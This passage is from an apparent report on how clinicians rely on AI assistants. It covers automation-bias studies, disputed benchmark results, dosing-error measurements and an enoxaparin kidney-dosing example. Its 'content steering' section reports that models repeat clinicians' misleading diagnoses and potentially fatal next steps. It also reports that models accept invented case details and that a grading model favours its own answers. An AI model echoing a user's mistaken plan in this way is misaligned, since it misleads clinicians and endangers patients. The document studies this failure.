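Most of the evidence on experience comes from studies of radiologists. In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The AI was simulated. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

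*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which nine radiologists read the same scans with and without real software for detecting aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. Half of the scans contained a false alarm. The radiologists were, from least to most experienced, residents, certified radiologists, and certified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain.

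| Measure | Least experienced | Middle | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: artery rated clear, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Kim and colleagues: artery rated clear, AI false alarm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

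Experience helped in these studies, but by very different amounts. The most experienced readers of mammograms still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while the neuroradiologists ignored the false alarms. In Milan the difference was small: wrong ratings misled the least experienced pair of radiologists 41.7% of the time and the most experienced pair 30.0% of the time. All of these groups were tiny, and both mammography studies included far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate.

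The type of error the AI makes may explain part of the contrast. When the AI raises a false alarm, a specialist can look at the spot it marked and see a normal artery, but when it misses something, she has no marked spot to examine. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience as they read 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where a commercial AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In the 14 cases where it had raised a false alarm, the share of women they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

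The readers always used the AI in the second round, so practice might explain why they handled false alarms better, but it can't explain why they missed more cancers. Their eyes settled on fewer points per second in the cases with missed cancers, which fits a less thorough search. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the study covered one company's software and readers with little experience of using AI. If the pattern also holds for written answers, a clinician with 14 years of experience would be more likely to catch a wrong dose of apixaban than a drug interaction that the assistant never mentioned.

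Clinicians don't always find false alarms easy to dismiss. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in about 70% of its misses and a similar share of its false alarms. Their accuracy still improved greatly because the AI was right much more often than they were on their own.

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone. Under time pressure, pathologists relied on it more. They didn't abandon correct estimates for wrong AI guidance more often, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth. A senior clinician who is short of time may therefore lose some of the protection her experience gives her against the AI's mistakes.

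### Whether explanations help clinicians spot errors

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians see where an AI went wrong by giving them recommendations from systematically biased models. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

Later results are more mixed. Pesapane and colleagues found that heatmaps cut the rate at which radiologists followed wrong ratings from 36.1% to 17.8%. However, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of three readings of the same 200 examinations, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The average score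 covers all cases, including those the AI got right, so it could rise even if explanations made the AI's errors more persuasive.

Heatmaps are also a poor guide to how a language model's explanation will affect clinicians. A radiologist can see when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a breast, but a language model asked to justify a wrong diagnosis will usually write a competent paragraph in its favour. The primary care physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues benefited at least as much from the prediction alone, so a longer justification is not a dependable safeguard.

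### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians can also be too sceptical. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reports the first well-known trial of GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid, run in late 2023. Fifty US physicians each worked through up to six written cases. Half the physicians had GPT-4 and ordinary resources, and the other half had ordinary resources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with ordinary resources. The physicians who had GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers, but most of that benefit didn't reach their own answers.

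Later trials found more benefit. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and testing, and those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians use an AI as either a first or a second opinion. Clinicians did better with either arrangement than with ordinary resources, according to *AI Consilium*, although neither trial showed that clinicians with AI do better than the AI alone.

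Physicians who score no higher with an AI's help than the AI scores alone are either failing to catch its errors reliably or also rejecting its correct answers. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, they did both. They rejected the AI's wrong advice 64.6% of the time when their own answer was right, but also rejected its correct advice 36% of the time when their own answer was wrong. Medical Economics reports that in about three quarters of studies on the subject, people overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical could therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

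Inaccurate advice from people can mislead physicians too. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice that people had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered the physicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A physician who asks a colleague instead of the assistant still has to judge whether the colleague is right.

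### Knowledge, seniority and specialty

Of the kinds of expertise, knowing the answer to the question at hand best protects clinicians from an assistant's mistakes. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, when the assistant's advice was wrong, physicians who already had the right answer kept it in 31 of 48 cases, and those who didn't have it reached it in none of 44. All 46 physicians worked in dermatology, and at least 33 had four or more years of practice after residency. An assistant is most useful when clinicians don't know the answer, which is also when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

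Seniority helps partly because senior clinicians tend to know more. It provides less protection under time pressure, and readers with a median of 14 years' experience still missed cancers that the AI had missed. Specialty is hard to separate from seniority, since the neuroradiologists who ignored the AI's false alarms about aneurysms were also the oldest readers. The false alarms still seemed to influence their general radiology colleagues slightly, though these colleagues were certified and had five or more years in the field. With three people in each group, this is only weak evidence that specialty provides additional protection.

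The previous section's invented example assumed that physicians act on 50% of wrong answers about a dose, and these results allow a rough check of that figure. In the seeded-error trial, the first-choice diagnosis was wrong in about 38% of misleading cases, and in the dermatology experiment the final answer was wrong in 66%. At those rates, 1,000 wrong answers about a prescription drug would expose between 190 and 330 patients, compared with 250 in the example. The range includes errors that physicians would have made alone, and it comes from questions about diagnosis and textbook dermatology, not dosing.

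It also comes from physicians who were mostly working within their training, whereas clinicians often ask assistants about other specialties. In the closest test of that situation, Xu and colleagues asked primary care physicians to name skin diseases from a photograph, and the physicians got 11.5% right on their own. A clinician who is right so rarely has few correct answers to defend against an assistant's wrong ones, so an assistant shouldn't rely on her to catch its mistakes, however many years she has practised.

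## How often assistants are wrong on clinicians' questions

Clinicians miss many of an assistant's mistakes, so the error rate matters. Published rates range from 0.4% of answers to more than 70%, mostly because researchers asked different questions and defined errors differently. Several of the best-known figures come from companies that sell the assistants, or from studies those companies helped run.

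### Exam scores and HealthBench

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski recalls that in the summer of 2025 OpenEvidence announced the first AI to score 100% on the US medical licensing exam. A perfect score is weak evidence of how well a model answers clinicians' questions. Exam writers supply every fact needed and print the right answer among the options, whereas the physician of the 82-year-old woman has no options to choose from and may forget to mention her weight. Old exam questions also circulate online with their answers, so a model may have seen them in training. And a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model leaves out something important. A model that picks "apixaban 2.5 mg" gets full marks, even if it would miss that a real patient with the same details also takes itraconazole.

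HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to clinical practice. It contains 5,000 conversations and draws on the work of 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Introducing HealthBench*. The assistant writes the next reply in a conversation, and a second model checks it against a list of criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes about 48,000 criteria in five categories, which include accuracy and completeness but also communication quality and following instructions. OpenAI found that its grading model, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

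But the score combines medical and stylistic faults. Kucharski reports that OpenEvidence complained its tool scored 20% worse on one item for leaving out a particular email header. A clinician can't tell from the total how many points were lost for style and how many for medical errors such as wrong doses.

### Two studies of real queries with opposite winners

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. Half of the sampled questions included patient details. The final set had 620 questions from 30 specialties, and 149 practising physicians judged answers to questions in their own fields. Each saw two answers side by side, without knowing which systems had written them, and chose the better one for accuracy, usefulness, completeness,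 verifiability and sourcing. The systems were OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the three general models could search the web.

OpenEvidence won on all five measures. Each system's score was its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25%, Claude and Gemini each scored about −2%, and GPT-5.5 scored −21%. Many comparisons were ties. When physicians compared the accuracy of OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45% of cases, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and saw no difference in the other 40%.

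These figures are preferences and can't be converted into error rates, because the physician may have been choosing between two safe answers or two dangerous ones. Length also affected the ratings. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is too little time to look much up.

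OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed, 1.2% completed the survey. About half of these respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, but the tool also came out ahead, by a smaller margin, among those who didn't.

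Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York health system, had published the opposite result in Nature Medicine on June 12, 2026. They compared two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did best on all three parts of the test, which were 500 licensing-exam questions from the public MedQA set, 500 HealthBench items and 100 real queries.

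Clinicians at NYU Langone had typed the real queries into the health system's own version of GPT, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies. Twelve physicians, three per answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. The AI summary above Google's search results scored 3.27, also higher than OpenEvidence and UpToDate. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84. If the overall score is a simple average, its other three ratings averaged about 3.37, so presentation accounted for some of its deficit.

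*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for a retraction and an apology. The company argued that the general models' training data had included the exam and HealthBench questions. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the NYU team had asked to use OpenEvidence's software to power an in-house assistant and the company had refused. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the results, since the team had released only sample queries. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and institution required.

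The contamination objection is strong for the two public tests. A peer reviewer also raised it, and pointed out that an OpenAI model was grading OpenAI's models on OpenAI's test. The authors responded by using three companies' models as graders and adding the 100 real queries. Because those queries had never been public, contamination doesn't explain why all 12 physicians ranked the general models higher. UpToDate's complaint still applies to the physicians' ratings, because outsiders can't check whether the 100 queries were typical.

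Much of the disagreement may arise because each study took its queries from users of the kind of tool that won. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research and education centre, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If other clinicians do the same, the logs of OpenEvidence and of a hospital's GPT will each contain more of the questions that tool is good at. The NYU team also seems not to have matched its graders to the topic. A hospital choosing between the tools would learn more by having its own specialists grade answers to its own clinicians' questions.

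### How often the advice could cause severe harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of how often an answer could have injured a patient, which neither ranking shows. The team, led from Stanford and Harvard, released it in December 2025 and published a much revised version in July 2026. The test's 100 cases come from messages in which primary care physicians at Stanford asked specialists about real patients, with details changed to protect privacy. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

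For each case, the researchers listed about 42 actions a physician might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 meant that taking the action could severely harm the patient, and a 9 meant that omitting it could. The assistant wrote a plan in its own words, and a grading model matched the plan to the list. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it as severe.

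In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, and wants to continue treatment. Two assistants gave conflicting plans, each of which read like a competent colleague's. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs.

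In a test of 20 language models and four retrieval tools for clinicians, the share of cases in which a system's response had the potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The retrieval tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that in the first version of the test, which instead counted severe errors per 100 cases, GPT-5 made 14.5 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini made 40.1.

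These percentages probably overstate how often an answer would hurt someone. The grading model often recorded an omission when a plan implied an action without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told. Each case had also puzzled a primary care physician enough to ask for help. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as real-world event rates.

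The grading looks sound. It agreed with physicians' labels slightly better than the physicians agreed with each other, probably because the model only had to match a plan to a list that specialists had already rated. When Feng and colleagues asked models to judge which answer was better, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians'.

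Public agencies and foundations funded NOHARM. Some of its authors consult for Google or Google DeepMind, and Google's models did the main grading. OpenAI's models still scored highest among the general-purpose models when models from Google and Anthropic graded them.

Vendors have used the results selectively. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announces that AMBOSS's own tool came first, while Doximity announced that its tool came first for safety, ahead of OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence advised taking the test "with a grain of salt", but in the same statement praised the test's finding that physicians who were free to use any tool chose OpenEvidence most often. The retrieval tools did not differ significantly, so a first-place ranking gives buyers little reason to choose one over another.

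A plan to do nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the assistants had. Physicians who get no answer will usually still do something, so Wu and colleagues also tested a more realistic alternative. They had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians did better when they could use AI, but even those who used it scored below the leading models working alone.

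### Why omissions are hard to notice

Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks exactly like a complete one. To notice an omission such as the itraconazole interaction, a clinician has to work out independently what a complete answer would contain, which is most of the work she hoped the assistant would save her.

Researchers can spot omissions more easily than clinicians can. The NOHARM team had a list of actions for every case before it read any answers. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues saw two answers at once, so an item that appeared in only one of them stood out, whereas a clinician with a patient in the room normally sees a single answer.

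In the NOHARM trial, physicians also often left appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, so few of them explored its advice at length. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, they would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice to them. The physicians' plans and the model's advice therefore each included useful steps that the other lacked.

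The makers of assistants can reduce omissions in some products by prompting for complete recommendations. Such a prompt improved the general models but made the clinical retrieval tools worse, perhaps because the tools' makers had already tuned their instructions. Having a second model review the plan also helped if the reviewer was strong. Review by a model from a different company beat a model's review of its own work by an average of 2.6 percentage points, presumably because models from different companies omit different things.

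### Errors in doses

The most detailed recent measurement of dosing errors is *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), which covers patients whose kidneys have failed. Six investigators each asked six assistants three questions between July and September 2025, almost always using the free versions. One question was about cefepime, an antibiotic, for a 25-year-old woman with a sudden kidney injury. The others were about antibiotics for two children on machines that filter the blood continuously. The investigators compared each regular dose the assistants gave with one they had agreed on from the literature, and with LexiComp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. They also repeated the questions to see whether the answers changed.

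| Assistant | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with LexiComp | Average spread in daily dose on repeating the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% |
| Google Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% |

The first two columns differ because the references disagree with each other, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. The last column doesn't depend on any reference and gives the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest. ChatGPT's highest dose was on average almost six times its lowest, and in the worst case across all the assistants, the highest dose was 11 times the lowest. Two doses that far apart can't both be right for the same patient, and a clinician who asks only once can't tell which one she got.

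Claude made one such error in an answer about a two-year-old who weighed 10 kg. It correctly calculated how fast the machine would clear meropenem, another antibiotic, from her blood, but then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day without explaining how it got that dose. The literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg, so she would have received at most half of what she needed to fight the infection. A physician who skimmed the equations would probably have been reassured by them.

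These rates come from models that are now more than a year old, answering three deliberately difficult questions on which there is little published evidence. They don't apply to a drug like apixaban, whose label gives an explicit rule. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, which tested still older models on whole drug regimens, intensive-care clinicians found life-threatening recommendations in 16% to 57% of the regimens proposed by GPT-4 and three other models from the same period. No comparable study seems to have measured how often current models get everyday doses wrong.

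### What an average score hides

An assistant can have a higher average score than another and still be far more dangerous. Suppose one assistant scores 95 out of 100 on each of 1,000 answers because it always leaves out some minor detail. A second scores 97 on 990 answers and zero on the other ten, each of which would seriously injure a patient, so its average is just over 96. NOHARM deals with this by giving a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one and by reporting the rate of severe errors separately.

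Averages can also hide weakness on one kind of question. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several scenarios and 4 on one about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour such as drug use safer). An addiction clinician would care much more about the 4 than about the average.

OpenAI published both an average score and an error rate when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026. The average comes from HealthBench Professional, a new test of clinical conversations that OpenAI built. The product scored 59.0, compared with 48.1 for the same GPT-5.4 model without the clinical setup and 43.7 for physicians with web access and unlimited time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI made the test hard on purpose, and about a third of the examples came from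 doctors trying to make models fail, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of everyday answers are wrong.

The error rate comes from 6,924 conversations that doctors had with the assistant in their daily work before the launch. They rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Assuming one rated response per conversation, about 28 failed. Some of these may have been harmless inaccuracies, but the true number was probably higher because the doctors would have missed some errors, especially omissions. The earlier example of harm at scale assumed that 1% of answers are dangerously wrong. OpenAI's figure is less than half that rate, and the best result on NOHARM's harder cases is almost three times that rate.

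Small tests can miss rare errors. If an assistant makes a severe error in one answer out of 1,000, a test with 100 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, and a test with 620 queries has a 54% chance. A test needs about 3,000 queries to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The NYU team found no significant difference between the assistants in harmful content, but 100 queries could have revealed only a large difference. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks also provide less information than 1,100 independent cases would, because an assistant that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others. Based on the correlations that Wu and colleagues report and the standard formula, the tasks are equivalent to about 120 to 180 independent cases.

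It is even harder to tell whether an update has made an assistant more dangerous. A company would need to grade about 23,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of severe errors from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. That is more than three times the number of conversations that OpenAI's doctors tested before the launch.

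## Missing patient facts and mistaken assumptions in the question

An assistant can reason correctly and still give a dangerous answer if the clinician's question leaves out an important fact or contains a mistake. Before recommending anything, it has to work out which facts the answer depends on and which of the clinician's statements to check.

### A dose that depends on the formula

Another 82-year-old woman weighs 50 kg, is 160 cm tall, and has a serum creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. She has a clot in a deep leg vein, and her physician asks an assistant what dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, to give her. The current US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *Enoxaparin Sodium injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), sets the treatment dose at 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, which is 100 mg a day for her. If her creatinine clearance, a measure of how quickly the kidneys filter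 the blood, is below 30 mL/min, the label halves this to 1 mg per kilogram once a day, or 50 mg.

Clinicians usually estimate clearance from a blood test instead of measuring it. For drug doses they have traditionally used the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a woman is:

Clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine)

For this patient that is 58 × 50 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.6), or about 21 mL/min.

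Her laboratory report will probably show a different number, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which comes from an equation called CKD-EPI 2021. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL, the equation is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

This gives 142 × 0.371 × 0.601 × 1.012, or about 32 mL/min, for a body surface area of 1.73 m². Hers is only about 1.49 m², so her kidneys filter about 32 × 1.49 ÷ 1.73, or 28 mL/min.

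| Estimate | Result | Dose under the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft–Gault | 21 mL/min | 50 mg a day |
| CKD-EPI 2021, as the laboratory reports it | 32 mL/min per 1.73 m² | 100 mg a day |
| CKD-EPI 2021, corrected for body size | 28 mL/min | 50 mg a day |

Only the uncorrected laboratory figure leads to the higher dose, and it is the only one the physician can read off the report without a calculation. Clinicians should correct it for the patient's body size before choosing a dose, according to an interview in HCPLive (2026). The difference matters because enoxaparin builds up when the kidneys are failing. On a fixed 40 mg a day, patients with a clearance below 30 had 65% more exposure on average, according to Sanofi-Aventis' *Lovenox Injection*, the label for the brand-name version. At treatment doses, older patients also bled more often than younger ones.

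The label's dosing section gives the cut-off of 30 without naming a formula. Drug labels use several methods of estimating kidney function, and some older labels rely on outdated equations, according to *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease*, a guide from NIDDK, the US federal institute for kidney disease. In June 2026 five US pharmacy organisations backed replacing Cockcroft–Gault with CKD-EPI 2021, corrected for body size. The National Kidney Foundation (2026), which published their statement, notes that Cockcroft–Gault came from data on 249 white men, with an estimated adjustment for women. But its evidence that CKD-EPI 2021 predicts drug clearance better comes from antibiotics, and a perspective article in Clinical Chemistry focused on the pitfalls of switching.

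Either method gives this patient 50 mg a day if the physician applies it properly. But an assistant could retrieve the new recommendation to use eGFR, skip the correction and double her dose, all while citing a genuine source. For a large patient, the correction raises the figure instead of lowering it, as in one of the worked cases in the National Kidney Foundation's *Case Vignettes Answers* (2026).

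### Which facts to ask for

A missing fact is worth asking about if its plausible values would lead to different actions. The Cockcroft–Gault formula shows which missing facts meet this test for this patient. Each row below changes one fact and keeps the others the same.

| Missing fact | When the dose would be twice a day instead of once |
|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.1 mg/dL or lower |
| Weight | Above 70 kg |
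| Age | 58 or younger |
| Sex | Never, since a man's clearance would be 25 |
| Height | Never, since the formula doesn't use it |

A physician who writes "an elderly woman, 50 kg, creatinine 1.6" has given enough information to settle the dose with the formula. An assistant that asked for her exact age and height would waste the physician's time. The assistant most needs her creatinine, because even a barely abnormal value of 1.2 mg/dL would put her below the cut-off.

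The formula omits some important facts. Every such estimate assumes stable creatinine, so if hers was 0.9 yesterday, her kidneys may be filtering far less than 21 mL/min. The dose also depends on why she needs the drug. The labeled dose for preventing clots in a bedridden patient with a clearance below 30 is 30 mg once a day, regardless of weight. The label also rules out enoxaparin for anyone who is bleeding heavily or has had an immune reaction to heparin, a related drug, within the past 100 days, and it warns of bleeding around the spinal cord in patients who have a spinal puncture or an epidural.

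Asking about all of this before answering would be tedious, and the short chats in the NOHARM trial suggest that many clinicians wouldn't reply. If one missing fact decides between two answers, the assistant can give both: "50 mg once a day if her creatinine is above 1.1 mg/dL, and 50 mg every 12 hours if it is 1.1 or lower, provided that it is stable." It can list the exclusions in another sentence.

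The condition should use facts that the clinician can read directly. "Once a day if her clearance is below 30" states the label correctly, but it could lead the physician to look at the laboratory report, see 32 and choose the higher dose.

Conditional answers become impractical when several facts are missing. If a physician asks which antibiotic to prescribe for a urinary infection without mentioning pregnancy, allergies, kidney function or earlier resistant infections, there are 16 combinations to cover even if each fact is a simple yes or no. The assistant should then ask for the missing facts, starting with the one that would rule out the most options. It should also ask first when following the wrong branch of a conditional answer could seriously harm the patient before anyone noticed. In an emergency, it can give the step that is right in every case and ask for the fact that determines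 the next one.

Tests with complete cases reveal little about this skill. Medical Economics describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, that gave 21 language models 29 cases in stages. With complete information, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations a physician draws up early on. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a list can be wrong in more ways than a single answer.

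Who describes the case also matters. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that members of the public who discussed written cases with three older chatbots identified the right condition less than 35% of the time, although the chatbots had done better when researchers entered the cases directly. Clinicians know better than the public which facts matter, at least within their own specialty.

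### False details in the question

The physician might instead write, "Her creatinine clearance is 32. What dose of enoxaparin?" The physician has mistaken the eGFR on the laboratory report for a clearance. An assistant that accepts the number will recommend 50 mg every 12 hours, which follows the label for a clearance of 32 but is twice what the patient should get. If the question also includes her age, weight and creatinine, the assistant can recalculate the clearance and point out the conflict. Otherwise it can ask where the 32 came from.

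Language models often accept false details. Researchers at Mount Sinai wrote 300 cases, each with one invented disease, laboratory value or clinical sign, and gave them to six models. Medical Economics (2025) reports that, without safeguards, the models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in up to 83% of cases. The most likely continuation of a case that mentions a disease is text about that disease, whether or not it exists.

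Real clinicians seldom invent diseases, but they do misremember names and mistype numbers. An assistant with retrieval has a chance of spotting a disease that doesn't exist, because its search will find nothing. A plausible wrong number is harder to spot. Suppose the physician enters the weight in pounds, 110, and the assistant reads it as kilograms. Cockcroft–Gault then gives 47 mL/min, and the dose becomes 110 mg every 12 hours, or 220 mg a day instead of 50.

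The assistant can't reject that entry, since some women who are 160 cm tall weigh 110 kg. But it can begin its answer with "For a woman of 82 who weighs 110 kg (body mass index 43)", and a physician who has just examined a thin woman will probably notice the error. Repeating the inputs takes one line and also exposes facts that the assistant has misread or assumed.

### Content steering

A clinician's question may also contain an opinion, such as a suspected diagnosis or a plan. Content steering occurs when a model repeats that opinion as if it were its own analysis. The clinician can see flattery or open agreement, but a steered answer looks like an independent opinion that happens to match hers.

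Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect with 61 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They tested 21 variants of eight models, where each variant is a model set to do a particular amount of reasoning before answering. Each variant first got the case alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and list of sensible next steps. In a misleading version, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced physician might make. They ran every combination 20 times and told the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

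Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 variants improved. Misleading reasoning lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, with losses ranging from none for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, but more reasoning made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

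The gain in these averages occurred only when the right diagnosis was already on the clinician's list, so a model that copied the whole list would have scored a perfect gain and told her nothing new. The loss occurred when the diagnosis was missing from her list, which is when she needed the model to supply it. In this experiment, sharing the list first could never raise the chance that either the clinician or the model had thought of the right diagnosis, and it often lowered it. The averages therefore don't show that clinicians gain about four times as much by sharing their views as they risk.

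Lopez and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the models reasoned better or echoed the expert, but their results suggest that echoing accounts for much of the gain. After the models saw the expert's reasoning, the share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share that had at least three next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The misleading list had one diagnosis deleted, but the rest still came from experts, so some benefit should have remained if expert thinking had helped the models reason. Instead, a gain of 20.4 points became a loss of 5.4, though the bad next steps may explain part of that change.

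All 21 variants put the right diagnosis first more often when given expert reasoning. Some of that improvement was probably real, because picking the best item from a list takes more than copying the list. A clinician who wants help ranking five possible diagnoses may therefore benefit from sharing them.

The same thing happened with lists that real clinicians had written for an earlier trial. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's list rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. But the researchers ran this test only on GPT-4o, one of the models that clinicians' input influenced most.

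### Harmful next steps

Physicians rated how badly each mistaken next step could hurt the patient. Of the 246 that could do some harm, 27 could have caused or hastened death. The table gives the share of steps in each category that a model repeated in at least one of its 20 runs.

| Model | Mild harm | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
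| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

These figures overstate the risk from a single answer, because a step counts even if it appeared only once in 20 tries. They also include steps that a model would have suggested anyway. Seeing the harmful steps raised their overlap with Gemini 3 Pro's answers by at most about half a percentage point, so most of its "echoes" were probably of this kind. For GPT-4o, the overlap rose by 34 points.

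Fourteen of the 21 variants repeated fewer steps as the potential harm increased. This is reassuring for the newer models, but even GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated seven of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once.

Many of the dangerous steps appeared in only some of a model's 20 answers, so the researchers tried keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of them. On average, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested, and it helped much less with the worst models. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps. Running each question 20 times costs more, but the maker of an assistant could do so only for questions that include a plan.

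A simpler remedy was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure. Adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input let GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recover the correct diagnoses they had missed because of misleading reasoning, while keeping the benefit of expert reasoning. Telling the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician had a similar effect. With these two prompts and a combination of them, the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%.

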